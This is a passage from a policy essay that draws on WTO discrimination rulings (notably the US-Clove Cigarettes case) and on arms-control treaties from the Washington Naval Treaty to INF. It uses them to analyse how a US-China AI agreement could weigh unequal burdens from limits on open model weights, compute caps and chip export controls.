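Proposers can also show good faith by giving something up. In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, reproduces his post. The delay is some evidence against Ma's prediction that no company would slow down. But Anthropic chose the delay itself and gave up little, and Amodei had promised in September that pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The chip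 controls cost Anthropic little, because the lost sales are Nvidia's.

If the lead exists only to give democracies time to be careful, someone should be able to say how large it must be before the chip controls can ease. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Until Washington names a figure, Beijing has little reason to treat the controls as temporary.

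## How do trade tribunals and courts find discrimination in a neutral rule?

Trade tribunals hear accusations much like those Beijing and Washington make about AI rules. A government says its regulation protects the public, and a foreign competitor answers that it protects local industry. Joel Trachtman, a professor of international law, writes that protectionist rules are difficult to tell from rules that burden trade only incidentally. The World Trade Organization (WTO), to which China and the US both belong, has had to make that distinction many times. A panel, usually of three people, hears each dispute first. Until late 2019, the loser could appeal to a standing court, the Appellate Body, which developed most of the law on the subject.

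The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS) states the law on this question most plainly. Under Article XVII, a country that has opened a sector to foreign suppliers must treat them no less favourably than its own. Paragraph 3 adds that even formally identical treatment is less favourable if it changes the conditions of competition in favour of domestic suppliers. The standard is an equal opportunity to compete, so a foreign company's loss of customers to a better rival does not by itself show discrimination.

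GATS also forbids favouring one foreign country over another. IATP's *MFN and the GATS* explains that in EC–Bananas (1997), a dispute about Europe's import licences, the panel and the Appellate Body both took this ban to cover de facto as well as formal discrimination, though for different reasons.

### Evidence in a rule's design

Japan taxed shochu, a local spirit, at much lower rates than whisky, brandy and gin. The rates depended on the type of drink, not its origin. In Japan–Alcohol (1996), the WTO's Appellate Body held that if the tax protected Japanese distillers, it was irrelevant whether legislators had intended that. Judges could usually tell whether a tax was protective from "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of the tax. The size of the gap between rates could be evidence, and so could the fact, noted in an earlier case, that almost all shochu came from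 Japan.

Chile then adopted a tax based on alcohol content. Spirits of up to 35% alcohol were taxed at 27%, and the rate rose four percentage points with each additional degree, reaching 47% for spirits above 39% alcohol. About three-quarters of Chilean production fell in the lowest bracket, and about 95% of competing imports fell in the highest. Most of the spirits sold in the highest bracket were Chilean, as Chile pointed out, but in Chile–Alcohol (1999) the Appellate Body did not think this outweighed the rest of the evidence. Chile's stated aims, which included raising revenue and discouraging drinking, did not explain why the tax rose so steeply over so few degrees.

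Under Chile–Alcohol, the US government likewise could not show that a limit on open weights was fair just by pointing out that OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models.

### Identical duties in Korea and the Dominican Republic

From 1990, South Korea required small butchers to sell either domestic or imported beef, but not both. By 1998, about 45,000 shops sold domestic beef and about 5,000 sold imported beef. Korea defended the system as having "perfect regulatory symmetry" because neither kind of shop could sell the other's beef.

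In Korea–Beef (2001), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected Korea's defence that its law treated domestic and imported beef alike. It held that a formal difference in treatment is neither necessary nor sufficient for a violation. Korea also argued that butchers had freely chosen which beef to sell, but the law had forced them to choose by barring them from selling both.

Korea also defended separate shops as a way to stop some butchers from passing off cheap imported beef as expensive Korean beef. The judges accepted that separate shops reduced the temptation. But Korea used record-keeping, inspections and fines against similar frauds, in which sellers passed off dairy cattle as Hanwoo, the prized native breed, or misdescribed pork and seafood. The judges ruled that separate shops were not "necessary" because Korea could have done the same for imported beef.

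A tribunal can uphold a uniform duty even when it costs some companies more per unit sold. The Dominican Republic required every cigarette company to post the same bond, and Honduras complained that this cost its exporters more per cigarette. A bond that costs $100,000 adds 10 cents a packet for a company that sells a million packets and a dollar a packet for one that sells 100,000. In Dominican Republic–Cigarettes (2005), the Appellate Body rejected the complaint because the difference came from the importer's smaller sales. On that reasoning, a Chinese developer could not win merely by showing that an identical bill for resident evaluators took a larger share of its budget than of Anthropic's.

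The United States later cited the ruling as a general defence for any harm with a cause other than foreign origin. The Appellate Body answered that it had decided only that the bond itself had not caused the extra cost.

### The clove cigarette case

The United States made that argument in US–Clove Cigarettes, the case that comes closest to a dispute over open weights. In June 2009 Congress passed a ban, effective three months later, on cigarettes with flavours such as strawberry, vanilla, chocolate and clove, but exempted tobacco and menthol. According to a congressional report, the banned flavours appeal to young people. Indonesia, which had supplied virtually all the clove cigarettes imported in the previous three years, complained that the law treated its exports worse than American menthol cigarettes. It won before a panel in 2011, and the United States appealed. The Appellate Body's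 reasons are in the WTO's *United States* (2012).

Indonesia relied on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers mandatory rules about product characteristics. Nobody disputed that the ban was such a rule. To win, Indonesia also had to show that clove and menthol cigarettes were "like products" and that the law treated the imported clove cigarettes less favourably.

The panel had judged whether the two products were alike from the viewpoint of young smokers, because the law aimed to reduce youth smoking. The Appellate Body rejected this method and held that likeness depends on whether the products compete. A law may have several aims, and a judge's choice of one may decide the case. Worse, if the law's purpose determines which products are alike, competing products can be left out of the comparison before the tribunal considers whether the law treats them fairly.

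The American lawyers argued that people smoked menthol cigarettes out of addiction and clove cigarettes mainly at parties or as an experiment. The judges replied that both contain nicotine and can serve either purpose. It was enough that young smokers found the products interchangeable, even if not everyone did.

The Appellate Body next considered whether the ban harmed Indonesian imports. The United States wanted to compare all imported cigarettes with all American ones, noting that Indonesia could still sell regular and menthol cigarettes. The Appellate Body instead compared Indonesian imports, nearly all of them clove cigarettes, with the American cigarettes that competed with them. American manufacturers made at least 94% of the cigarettes sold in the country every year from 2000 to 2009, and menthol had about 26% of the market. The law had therefore banned clove cigarettes, which came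 mostly from Indonesia, while still allowing menthol cigarettes, which were mostly American.

The agreement recognises a government's right to regulate, so the judges held that harm to imports is lawful if it "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction". To decide whether it does, a panel examines the rule's design, structure and operation, especially whether it is even-handed.

The United States said it had exempted menthol cigarettes from its ban because banning them would put millions of addicted smokers into withdrawal, straining the health system, and would create a black market. The Appellate Body did not object to a government trying to limit the harm its rules cause. But menthol masks the harshness of tobacco just as clove does, and that was the reason for banning clove. Smokers are also addicted to nicotine, which they could still have got from regular cigarettes,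 so the Appellate Body found it "not clear" that either problem would arise.

This last step is the weakest in the ruling. The judges cited no evidence that menthol smokers would switch to regular cigarettes without trouble, and a government might reasonably not want to test this by banning menthol. *The Cloves AB Report* (2012), a post on a trade-law blog, concluded that the outcome probably rested mainly on scepticism about the distinction between clove and menthol cigarettes.

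The panel also rejected Indonesia's claim that the ban on clove cigarettes restricted trade more than necessary. The Appellate Body confirmed that the United States could ban clove cigarettes if it did so consistently, but found the exemption for menthol cigarettes unlawful. The United States kept both the ban and the exemption, and the two countries settled in 2014.

### Tuna and seals

Soon after the clove ruling, the Appellate Body applied the same test in US–Tuna II (2012). The United States allowed the "dolphin-safe" label only on tuna that met certain conditions, and most Mexican tuna did not qualify because boats caught it by encircling dolphins in the eastern tropical Pacific. Mexico argued that other fishing methods elsewhere also killed dolphins. The judges agreed that the United States could treat encirclement as especially harmful, but found its rules for other fisheries too lax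 for the risk to dolphins there.

The United States responded by tightening the conditions for those other fisheries. A later WTO report separately examined large boats using encircling nets in the eastern tropical Pacific, similar boats elsewhere, and all remaining fisheries. Mexico lost in 2018, ten years after the dispute began, when the Appellate Body accepted that the revised rules matched the risks.

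EC–Seal Products (2014) concerned a European Union ban on seal products that exempted those from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified for the exemption, while most Canadian and Norwegian ones did not. The Appellate Body decided that the ban was not a technical regulation, so it judged the ban under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods. There, harm to the conditions of competition is enough to show discrimination, and the government must then justify its rule under one of the listed exceptions. The trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn calls that list of legitimate aims exhaustive.

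The EU defended its ban on seal products under the exception for public morals. The judges accepted that concern for seals could justify a ban, but found that the EU had applied the indigenous exemption unfairly, partly because it had done too little to help Canadian Inuit use it.

The two routes often lead to the same result, but the defending government has a harder task under the GATT, where it must find its aim on the list of exceptions and prove that the rule meets the conditions attached. Under the clove test, it can rely on any legitimate aim.

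### The American version

Robert Howse (2012), in *More from Rob Howse on the Clove Cigarettes Case*, defended the Appellate Body's method and described the harm to imports as a "disparate impact". The term comes from American employment law, where the leading case is Griggs v. Duke Power (1971).

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. Since 1955 it had required a high-school diploma from anyone newly hired into its other departments. When the federal ban on job discrimination took effect in July 1965, it added passing scores on two aptitude tests. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate. It held that an employer whose requirement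 shut out far more Black than white applicants had to show that the requirement related to the job. Duke Power could not, because white employees hired before these requirements did the same work well without a diploma or a test. Menthol cigarettes provided a similar comparison in the clove dispute.

Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into statute in 1991. Under that statute, a worker can also win by showing that the employer refused an alternative practice that would have met its needs equally well with less unequal effects.

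The federal government has since turned against liability for neutral rules with unequal effects. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise enforcing it, and that December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. An order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue. But American negotiators who accepted an effects test for AI would be accepting reasoning that their own government opposes at home. The United States has used that reasoning successfully abroad, in the complaints it and other countries brought against Japan and Korea.

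### The weights clause under the clove test

A WTO panel could not judge the weights clause as it stands, because each government would be restricting its own developers and trade law protects foreign ones. But suppose the United States implemented the clause by banning the supply in the United States of any model above capability level C whose weights are public, and China complained. A panel could then have a case to judge.

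A panel might treat a file of model weights as a product, but the law is unsettled, and a download might instead count as a service. GATS would then apply. The Appellate Body held in Argentina–Financial Services (2016) that harm to foreign suppliers is enough to show discrimination under GATS, and that the government's reasons matter only under the exceptions.

Open and closed models are probably like products, because they compete. Programmers use both to write code, and Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service, which a closed model could also do. The American side could answer that customers choose open models because they want to modify the model or keep their data at home, and closed models don't meet those needs. That is true of some customers, but in the clove cigarettes case it was enough that the products were interchangeable for others.

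The danger of open weights would matter little in assessing likeness. In EC–Asbestos (2001), the Appellate Body treated a product's health risks as relevant to likeness because they influence what customers buy. But the person who downloads a model is rarely the one its misuse would hurt, so the risk may not affect their choice much.

A trade panel judging a US ban on open models would compare the Chinese models sold or offered in the United States with competing American ones. Most of the leading Chinese models are open and most of the leading American ones are closed, so the ban would remove much of the first group and little of the second. Washington could say that Chinese developers were free to close their models and sell access. But Indonesia was free to sell menthol cigarettes, and the US flavour ban was still ruled discriminatory. Selling access would be even less useful to Chinese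 developers because American customers distrust Chinese servers. That distrust is a private choice, as was the Korean butchers' decision about which beef to sell, but Chinese companies would have to face it only because the law had forbidden them to publish their models.

The date of the complaint would matter because a panel judges a rule as it stands when the panel is set up. If C were the level of the best closed model of October 2026, open models might not reach it until May 2027 or later. Until then, China could cite only projects that developers had abandoned because they expected the rule to apply. The Appellate Body has said that evidence of such "chilling" effects can be relevant, at least when it concerns producers in the regulating country.

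The United States would have a stronger case that a ban on publishing AI models draws a legitimate distinction than it had for its ban on clove cigarettes. It would argue that the ban aims to stop criminals from using dangerous abilities, and that the developer of a published model, unlike that of a closed one, can't recall it or keep its safeguards in place. Menthol cigarettes stayed legal despite having the feature that justified the clove ban, but closed models don't have the feature that would justify a ban on publication.

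China could reply that the harm to its developers has to stem *exclusively* from this distinction, and that criminals can also get dangerous abilities from closed models by tricking their way past the filters. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have everything that a download provides. The judges in the clove case also asked whether the feared harm would occur without the exemption, and China could similarly ask whether the ban would stop the harm. Models already published would stay in circulation, and developers in countries outside the agreement could keep publishing new ones.

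US conduct would be China's best evidence. According to press accounts, the testing programme that US officials described in August 2026 left out open-weight models. In Korea–Beef, the judges compared the disputed rule with the way Korea treated similar frauds. A panel that did the same would want to know why the United States considered open-weight models too dangerous to publish but had left them out of its testing programme. The United States might answer that a programme without legal force could hardly reach Chinese developers, or that it had changed its mind as models improved. The first answer would not explain why American open-weight models were also exempt.

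Even if the distinction is legitimate, the ban could be unlawful if its details are not even-handed. An exemption for models already on the market would be suspect if American companies had published most of the ones above C. So would a definition of publishing that let an American developer give its weights to dozens of cloud companies but stopped a Chinese developer from sharing them with Huawei. Testing closed models with their filters on would be defensible, because customers use them that way, but only if testers tried seriously to bypass the filters. After the tuna case, a panel would also expect the rules for closed developers to match the risk those developers pose, for example by requiring them to protect weights from theft.

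The ban would stand a better chance if it addressed the danger instead of the manner of release. It could require every model above C to have safeguards that users cannot remove, and an open developer that found a way to comply could still publish. Under the trade agreement, rules should specify performance rather than design where appropriate, although Indonesia lost its claim under that provision.

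A ban on publication that applied to every developer, had no exemptions and came with security duties for closed models would probably survive the clove test, even though it would mostly affect Chinese companies. A ban without those duties would be easier to challenge. Much would depend on evidence that is still thin, especially on how much more harm criminals do with an open model than with an equally capable closed one.

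### Security exceptions and missing judges

A real dispute would probably never reach the question of discrimination, because the defending government would call the rule a matter of national security. Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". GATS has a similar exception. In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a panel held that judges may review whether such an emergency exists. The United States maintains that each government decides this for itself, and it rejected a 2022 panel ruling that its steel tariffs did not qualify for the exception. China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security.

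The WTO's Appellate Body has also had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which leaves the panel's ruling without legal force because no one can hear the appeal. China, the European Union and others have agreed to have arbitrators hear appeals in disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

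No tribunal exists for an agreement on AI risk, and the US and Chinese announcements after the September summit did not provide for one. If the two governments created one, its judges could use only part of the test from the clove cigarette case. Trade law measures harm by lost opportunities to win customers, which the judges in that case could infer from sales figures. Washington and Beijing worry more about strategic losses. A compute cap might reduce a country's sales slightly and its military power greatly, and trade law offers no way to compare those losses.

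## What happened when arms treaties set common limits for unequal forces?

Arms negotiators have had to compare how much security each country would lose under a common limit, which trade judges can avoid doing. This required them to agree on what to count. Between 1922 and 1990 they tried a fixed ratio, a freeze at unequal numbers, an equal ceiling under which each side chose its own weapons, and an equal end point that required one side to cut much more than the other.

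### A ratio for battleships

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), usually called the Washington Naval Treaty, limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan to 315,000 tons, and France and Italy to 175,000 tons each. The 5:5:3 ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan also applied to aircraft carriers. The five powers agreed to abandon their existing building programmes and scrap the ships that the treaty did not list.

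The treaty restricted smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on their number. The navies soon competed in building cruisers of about that size, and in 1930 they had to negotiate a second treaty to limit these cruisers.

Whether the ratio hurt Japan depends on the baseline. Japan entered the talks with 55% as many capital ships as the United States and 18% of its GDP, according to the encyclopaedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. A 60% share was slightly more than Japan already had, and far more than it could have kept up in a building race. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, recognised that limits on the American fleet could work in Japan's favour, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan also gained from a freeze on fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The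 freeze excluded Hawaii but stopped the United States from strengthening its bases in the Philippines and Guam, which its larger fleet would have needed in a war against Japan.

Katō's chief naval aide drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. He represented officers who thought war with the United States was inevitable, and who wanted Japan to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible because American industry could build so many more ships. Many of them had wanted 70%. They also resented that the treaty put Japan's lower rank in writing.

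In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. At the naval talks in London it asked for a common upper limit on every navy to replace the treaty's ratio between fleets. Britain and the United States refused, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. The ratio was not Japan's only reason for leaving. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations, and a government bent on expansion would have resented most limits.

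### A freeze on missile launchers

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a five-year freeze on launchers, the silos and submarine tubes from which long-range missiles are fired. The United States kept its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The protocol to the *Interim Agreement* (1972) allowed the United States up to 710 submarine tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950, but the United States had to retire older launchers to go above 656 tubes, and the Soviet Union had to do the same to go above 740. Counting silos and these lower tube figures, the Soviet Union had 2,358 launchers to America's 1,710, or 38% more.

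The United States could accept this because it was ahead in much of what the agreement didn't count. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported in the mid-1970s that American missiles carried almost twice as many warheads as Soviet ones and were more accurate, and that the United States had three times as many long-range bombers. The United States had also begun fitting missiles with MIRVs, warheads that can each hit a separate target, so a Minuteman III in its silo counted as one launcher but could hit three targets.

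The effect of these limits also depended on what each side would have built without them. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American notes from the time, the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years. The agreement limited it to 62. The United States had no active programme for submarine missiles beyond fitting MIRVs to one type, and its next submarine could not arrive before 1978. The Soviet Union therefore gave up about 20 submarines compared with five years of unrestricted building, while the United States gave up almost nothing.

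An assessment in a National Institute for Public Policy archive (2022) describes how this divided Americans. Defenders compared the agreement with what they expected to happen without one, while critics looked at the numbers in the text, which were higher for the Soviet Union.

Moscow also objected that the agreement did not count the missile submarines of America's NATO allies. Its delegation said that if the allies built more, the Soviet Union could add the same number. The American delegation rejected this claim, and the two sides signed without settling the dispute.

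The freeze let both sides modernise their missiles, and they had failed to agree on what made a missile "heavy". The Soviet Union then developed much larger missiles for its existing silos. In September 1974 the CIA's director told President Ford and his advisers that two new types had double the throw weight of the missile they replaced, according to *SALT II*, a Pentagon history by the OSD Historical Office. Throw weight is the weight of warheads and aiming equipment that a missile can carry, so the Soviet Union could deploy more or bigger warheads without building new silos.

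### The Senate asks for equality

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted agreements with Moscow, responded to SALT I with an amendment. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate passed the amendment by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972.

Jackson never settled on one meaning of equality, as Michael Krepon shows in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009). On 3 August he asked for both countries to have the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal numbers of launchers, taking account of throw weight. By 7 September he was including bombers. On figures the two governments agreed for November 1978, the Soviet Union had 638 more missile launchers than the United States, but only 220 more if bombers were counted too. Krepon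 thinks the amendment was useful to Jackson mainly because it made him the judge of whether the next treaty was good enough.

The demand for equal numbers soon outweighed military judgment. In October 1974 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed limits of 2,400 launchers for his country and 2,200 for the United States. The difference was to compensate for British and French submarines. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, told President Ford that existing American plans called for only 1,976 launchers and that the extra 200 would not give Moscow a meaningful advantage. But he advised Ford to insist on equality because of the political reaction in the United States. Brezhnev was willing to grant the United States the right to 2,400 launchers if it promised not to exercise that right.

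At Vladivostok in November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 strategic missile launchers and heavy bombers. The United States had bargained for the right to build weapons it had no plans to build, so that the numbers would match. It also gained a real advantage, because the accord did not compensate the Soviet Union for American nuclear aircraft based in Europe.

### Equal ceilings and a free choice of weapons

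The Vladivostok accord let each side divide its limit of 2,400 among missile silos, submarine tubes and heavy bombers as it liked, an arrangement called freedom to mix. The Soviet Union relied mainly on land-based missiles, while the United States spread its forces more evenly, and neither had to copy the other's mix to meet the same limit.

The SALT II treaty (1979) kept this design. It lowered the ceiling to 2,250, starting in 1981, and added lower limits within it, including one of 1,200 on missiles with MIRVs. The table uses each side's holdings as of November 1978, which both governments accepted in a memorandum reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The totals and differences are calculated from those figures.

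| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| Cut needed to reach 2,250 | 34 | 254 |
| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 1,046 | 704 |
| Room to add under the ceiling of 1,200 | 154 | 496 |

The overall ceiling would have required the Soviet Union to give up more than seven times as many weapons as the United States. The ceiling on MIRVs favored the Soviet Union, which had started later on that technology and had more than three times as much room to grow as the United States.

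American critics cared more about throw weight. The treaty forbade both sides to build new fixed launchers for land-based missiles or to convert light launchers into heavy ones. The Soviet Union had about 300 heavy missiles and the United States had none, so this common rule preserved a Soviet monopoly for as long as the treaty lasted. Nixon had let Jackson choose Lieutenant General Edward Rowny as the military's representative at the talks. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, Rowny later put the Soviet advantage in throw weight at about 3.5 to 1.

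That ratio is not a clear measure of how much the United States lost. It had chosen to build small missiles, and James Schlesinger, Ford's defence secretary, said this was partly to avoid threatening Soviet silos. By 1975 he wanted a larger missile. SALT II would have allowed one, since each side could develop one new type of "light" missile as big as the largest light missile the Soviet Union already had.

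Paul Doty, a Harvard professor, told Time that American hawks based their arguments on throw weight and doves based theirs on warheads. Both measures had some merit. Analysts estimate a warhead's power against a hardened silo by raising its explosive yield to the power of two-thirds and dividing by the square of its typical miss distance. By this formula, halving the miss distance does as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Throw weight was therefore of little use in judging the threat to American silos unless one also knew how accurate the missiles were.

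American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s. American analysts believed the missiles missed by 220 to 280 metres, but *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet archives to show that the Soviet military's own estimates were about 350 to 400 metres. A warhead that misses by 375 metres is less than half as effective against a silo as one that misses by 250. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. The launcher count was also misleading, because for several years from 1980 about 100 old Soviet missiles in silos had no warheads.

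The Senate never voted on SALT II. President Carter asked it to delay in January 1980 because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty*). The dispute over throw weight had already weakened support for the treaty, but it is hard to say whether the dispute alone would have defeated it.

### Equal end points

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set a limit of zero for both sides on ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Soviet Union therefore destroyed 69% of the total.

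Moscow had at first refused this bargain. In 1981 President Reagan offered to give up the missiles that the United States was planning to put in Europe if the Soviet Union discarded its existing SS-20s, according to *Milestones*, a State Department history. In late 1983 the United States deployed its missiles and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, saw the bargain differently. He told The Moscow Times in 2012 that deploying the Soviet missiles had been a mistake because it had allowed the United States to put Pershing II missiles within five minutes' flight of Moscow, which was "like holding a gun to our head". The Soviet SS-20 could reach Western Europe but not the United States. So although the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, it lost very little ability to threaten Washington and removed a serious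 danger to Moscow.

Military spending was also a factor. Brookings (2016) notes that Gorbachev questioned spending so much on the military when the Soviet economy was in a dire state. His generals were less happy. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* (Savranskaya and Blanton) describes the sacrifice of the Oka, one of the Soviet military's most advanced missiles.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, in which the United States was strong, or the British and French nuclear forces. It also let each side send inspectors to the other's territory. American inspectors watched the destruction of every Soviet missile the treaty banned, according to a history of their agency kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew. Washington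 accused Russia of breaking it with a new missile, and complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many of the banned missiles as it liked.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, also set equal limits. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each have up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Warsaw Pact had many more tanks and guns than NATO, so it had to make most of the cuts. Western governments were already divided in 1987 over how much more to demand that Moscow cut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev's European Gamble*.

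Moscow accepted the treaty's limits partly because it was losing control of eastern Europe. Communist governments across the region had fallen, and Soviet troops were already leaving Hungary and Czechoslovakia, so Moscow could no longer have kept much of what the limits prohibited there. It also avoided some of the required cuts by moving tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply, before signing.

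The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set its limits by alliance, which caused trouble later. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and several of its members eventually joined NATO. Russia complained that limits drawn up for two equal blocs no longer matched the alliances, suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

### Lessons for compute and model releases

In most of these negotiations, the unit of measurement largely determined which side appeared to give up more, and each side preferred a unit that showed the other's advantage. An AI treaty would invite the same argument. Washington could object that a limit on the size of training runs ignores China's published models, and Beijing that a limit on published models ignores America's chips. Both would be right, much as Doty's hawks and doves were.

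Japan came to resent a 5 to 3 naval ratio, even though it was better than Japan's share when the talks began. This suggests that China could come to resent a freeze on chips. At the levels Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025, a freeze would fix a ratio of about 14 to 1 between American and Chinese owners. China has long argued that the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest nuclear arsenals, should make deep cuts before it joins them. Applied to compute, that argument would require the United States to cut first.

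SALT II also shows how to count something outsiders cannot see. A satellite photograph of a silo doesn't show how many warheads the missile inside carries. The treaty therefore counted every launcher of a type as having MIRVs once either side had tested that type with them, whatever a given launcher held. AI negotiators could similarly classify a data centre by the largest training run its chips could do, and a model by the most dangerous ability that testers had drawn out of it with its safeguards off.

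The freedom to mix weapons under a common limit would be harder to copy for AI. A treaty could, in principle, give each country one allowance for advanced models and let it choose between publishing them and selling access. But negotiators would have to agree on how many closed models equal one published model, and nobody has a defensible figure. SALT II could count one bomber as equal to one silo because both sides accepted a crude rule and neither weapon was in use.

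The INF Treaty suggests that a country might accept larger cuts than its rival if it gains something else in return. Gorbachev gave up a thousand more missiles than Reagan and got a safer capital and lower military spending. An American president who accepted a ceiling on training runs would give up more compute than China and would need a comparable gain, which might be inspections of Chinese data centres. China would need a gain of its own to accept limits on publishing weights, which is one reason to negotiate several AI rules together.

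### Where the comparison fails

Missiles were easier to count than AI capability will be to measure. SALT I relied on satellites and forbade deliberate concealment of the weapons it covered. Model weights fit on a few disks, and satellites cannot photograph what a model can do. The quality of missiles was also hard to judge, as the American error about Soviet accuracy shows, but it changed more slowly. Podvig's figures put the miss distance of the largest Soviet missile at 700 metres for the version deployed from 1974 and 370 metres for the one deployed from 1979. By the silo formula, that five-year improvement was worth roughly a sevenfold increase in yield. If the operations needed to train a given model fall by a factor of three each year, better algorithms would produce a sevenfold gain in less than two years. SALT I lasted five years before its terms came up for renewal, but an AI treaty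 with a fixed limit might be out of date in one or two.

Governments also owned the missiles. Gorbachev could order his army to destroy the Oka, and the state bore the cost but saved money on maintenance. Private companies hold most of the leading AI models and the chips that run them. A cap would cost them revenue, and they can lobby against it or move work to other countries. An American president would probably need Congress to pass a law binding them, and Jackson's success suggests how much a few determined legislators could influence the terms. Beijing has more power over its companies, but it also depends on them to publish the models that win a following abroad.

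Inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed. The greatest difference with AI is that once thousands of people have downloaded a model's published weights, nobody can confirm that every copy is gone, so no treaty can bring two countries down to an equal number of published models. Chips are more like missiles, because inspectors could count them, switch them off or dismantle them.

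## How could negotiators measure unequal effects and correct them?

AI negotiators could borrow from both trade law and arms control in a test with six steps:

1. Fix the baseline, meaning what would happen without the rule.
2. List the models that developers in each country would have trained and released over an agreed period.
3. Count which of those training runs and releases the rule would stop.
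4. Value each country's losses in a common unit.
5. Ask how far the danger that the rule addresses explains the difference.
6. Look for an equally safe rule that spreads the burden more evenly.

Neither government has publicly proposed such a test. The arithmetic is easy, but negotiators would argue over the baseline and the common unit, and the choice of either can reverse the result.

### How the baseline decides the answer

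In the earlier illustration of a compute cap, the largest Chinese training run today uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP and negotiators set a ceiling of 10^27. How much the ceiling holds China back depends on how fast Chinese runs would have grown without it, which in turn depends on American export controls.

| Growth of the largest Chinese run | Size after three years, no ceiling | Share lost to the ceiling |
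|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year (controls hold it back) | 7.8 × 10^26 | None |
| 5 times a year (same as American growth) | 6.25 × 10^27 | 84% |
| 10 times a year (China catches up on chips) | 5 × 10^28 | 98% |

The largest American run would shrink by 98% in every case. The ceiling would therefore burden only the United States in the first three years if the baseline includes the controls, but would burden both countries heavily if it does not.

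If Washington lifts the controls as part of the deal, and Chinese runs grow fivefold a year until they reach the ceiling, the largest run after three years is 10^27 FLOP. That is 28% larger than it would have been under the controls with no deal, and 84% smaller than with neither controls nor a ceiling. An American official could use the first comparison to call the deal a gift to China, and a Chinese official could use the second to call it a sacrifice, while both accept the same figures.

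Existing proposals differ on which baseline to use. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of negotiations, which would leave the controls in the baseline. By contrast, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that after a deal both countries could govern computing power "on equal terms", which would replace the controls that Washington now imposes alone.

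A minister deciding whether to sign has to compare the deal with what would happen if the talks failed, in which case the controls would presumably remain. But this baseline is a poor guide to whether a rule is even-handed, because a country could tighten its controls just before the talks and then point out how little its rival would lose by signing.

The US loosened and then tightened its chip export controls within a year. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and other American chipmakers could sell high-end chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The rule of November 2026 tightened access again, and it covers more than shipments to the five named countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter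 anywhere now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to give a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre later takes on such a customer.

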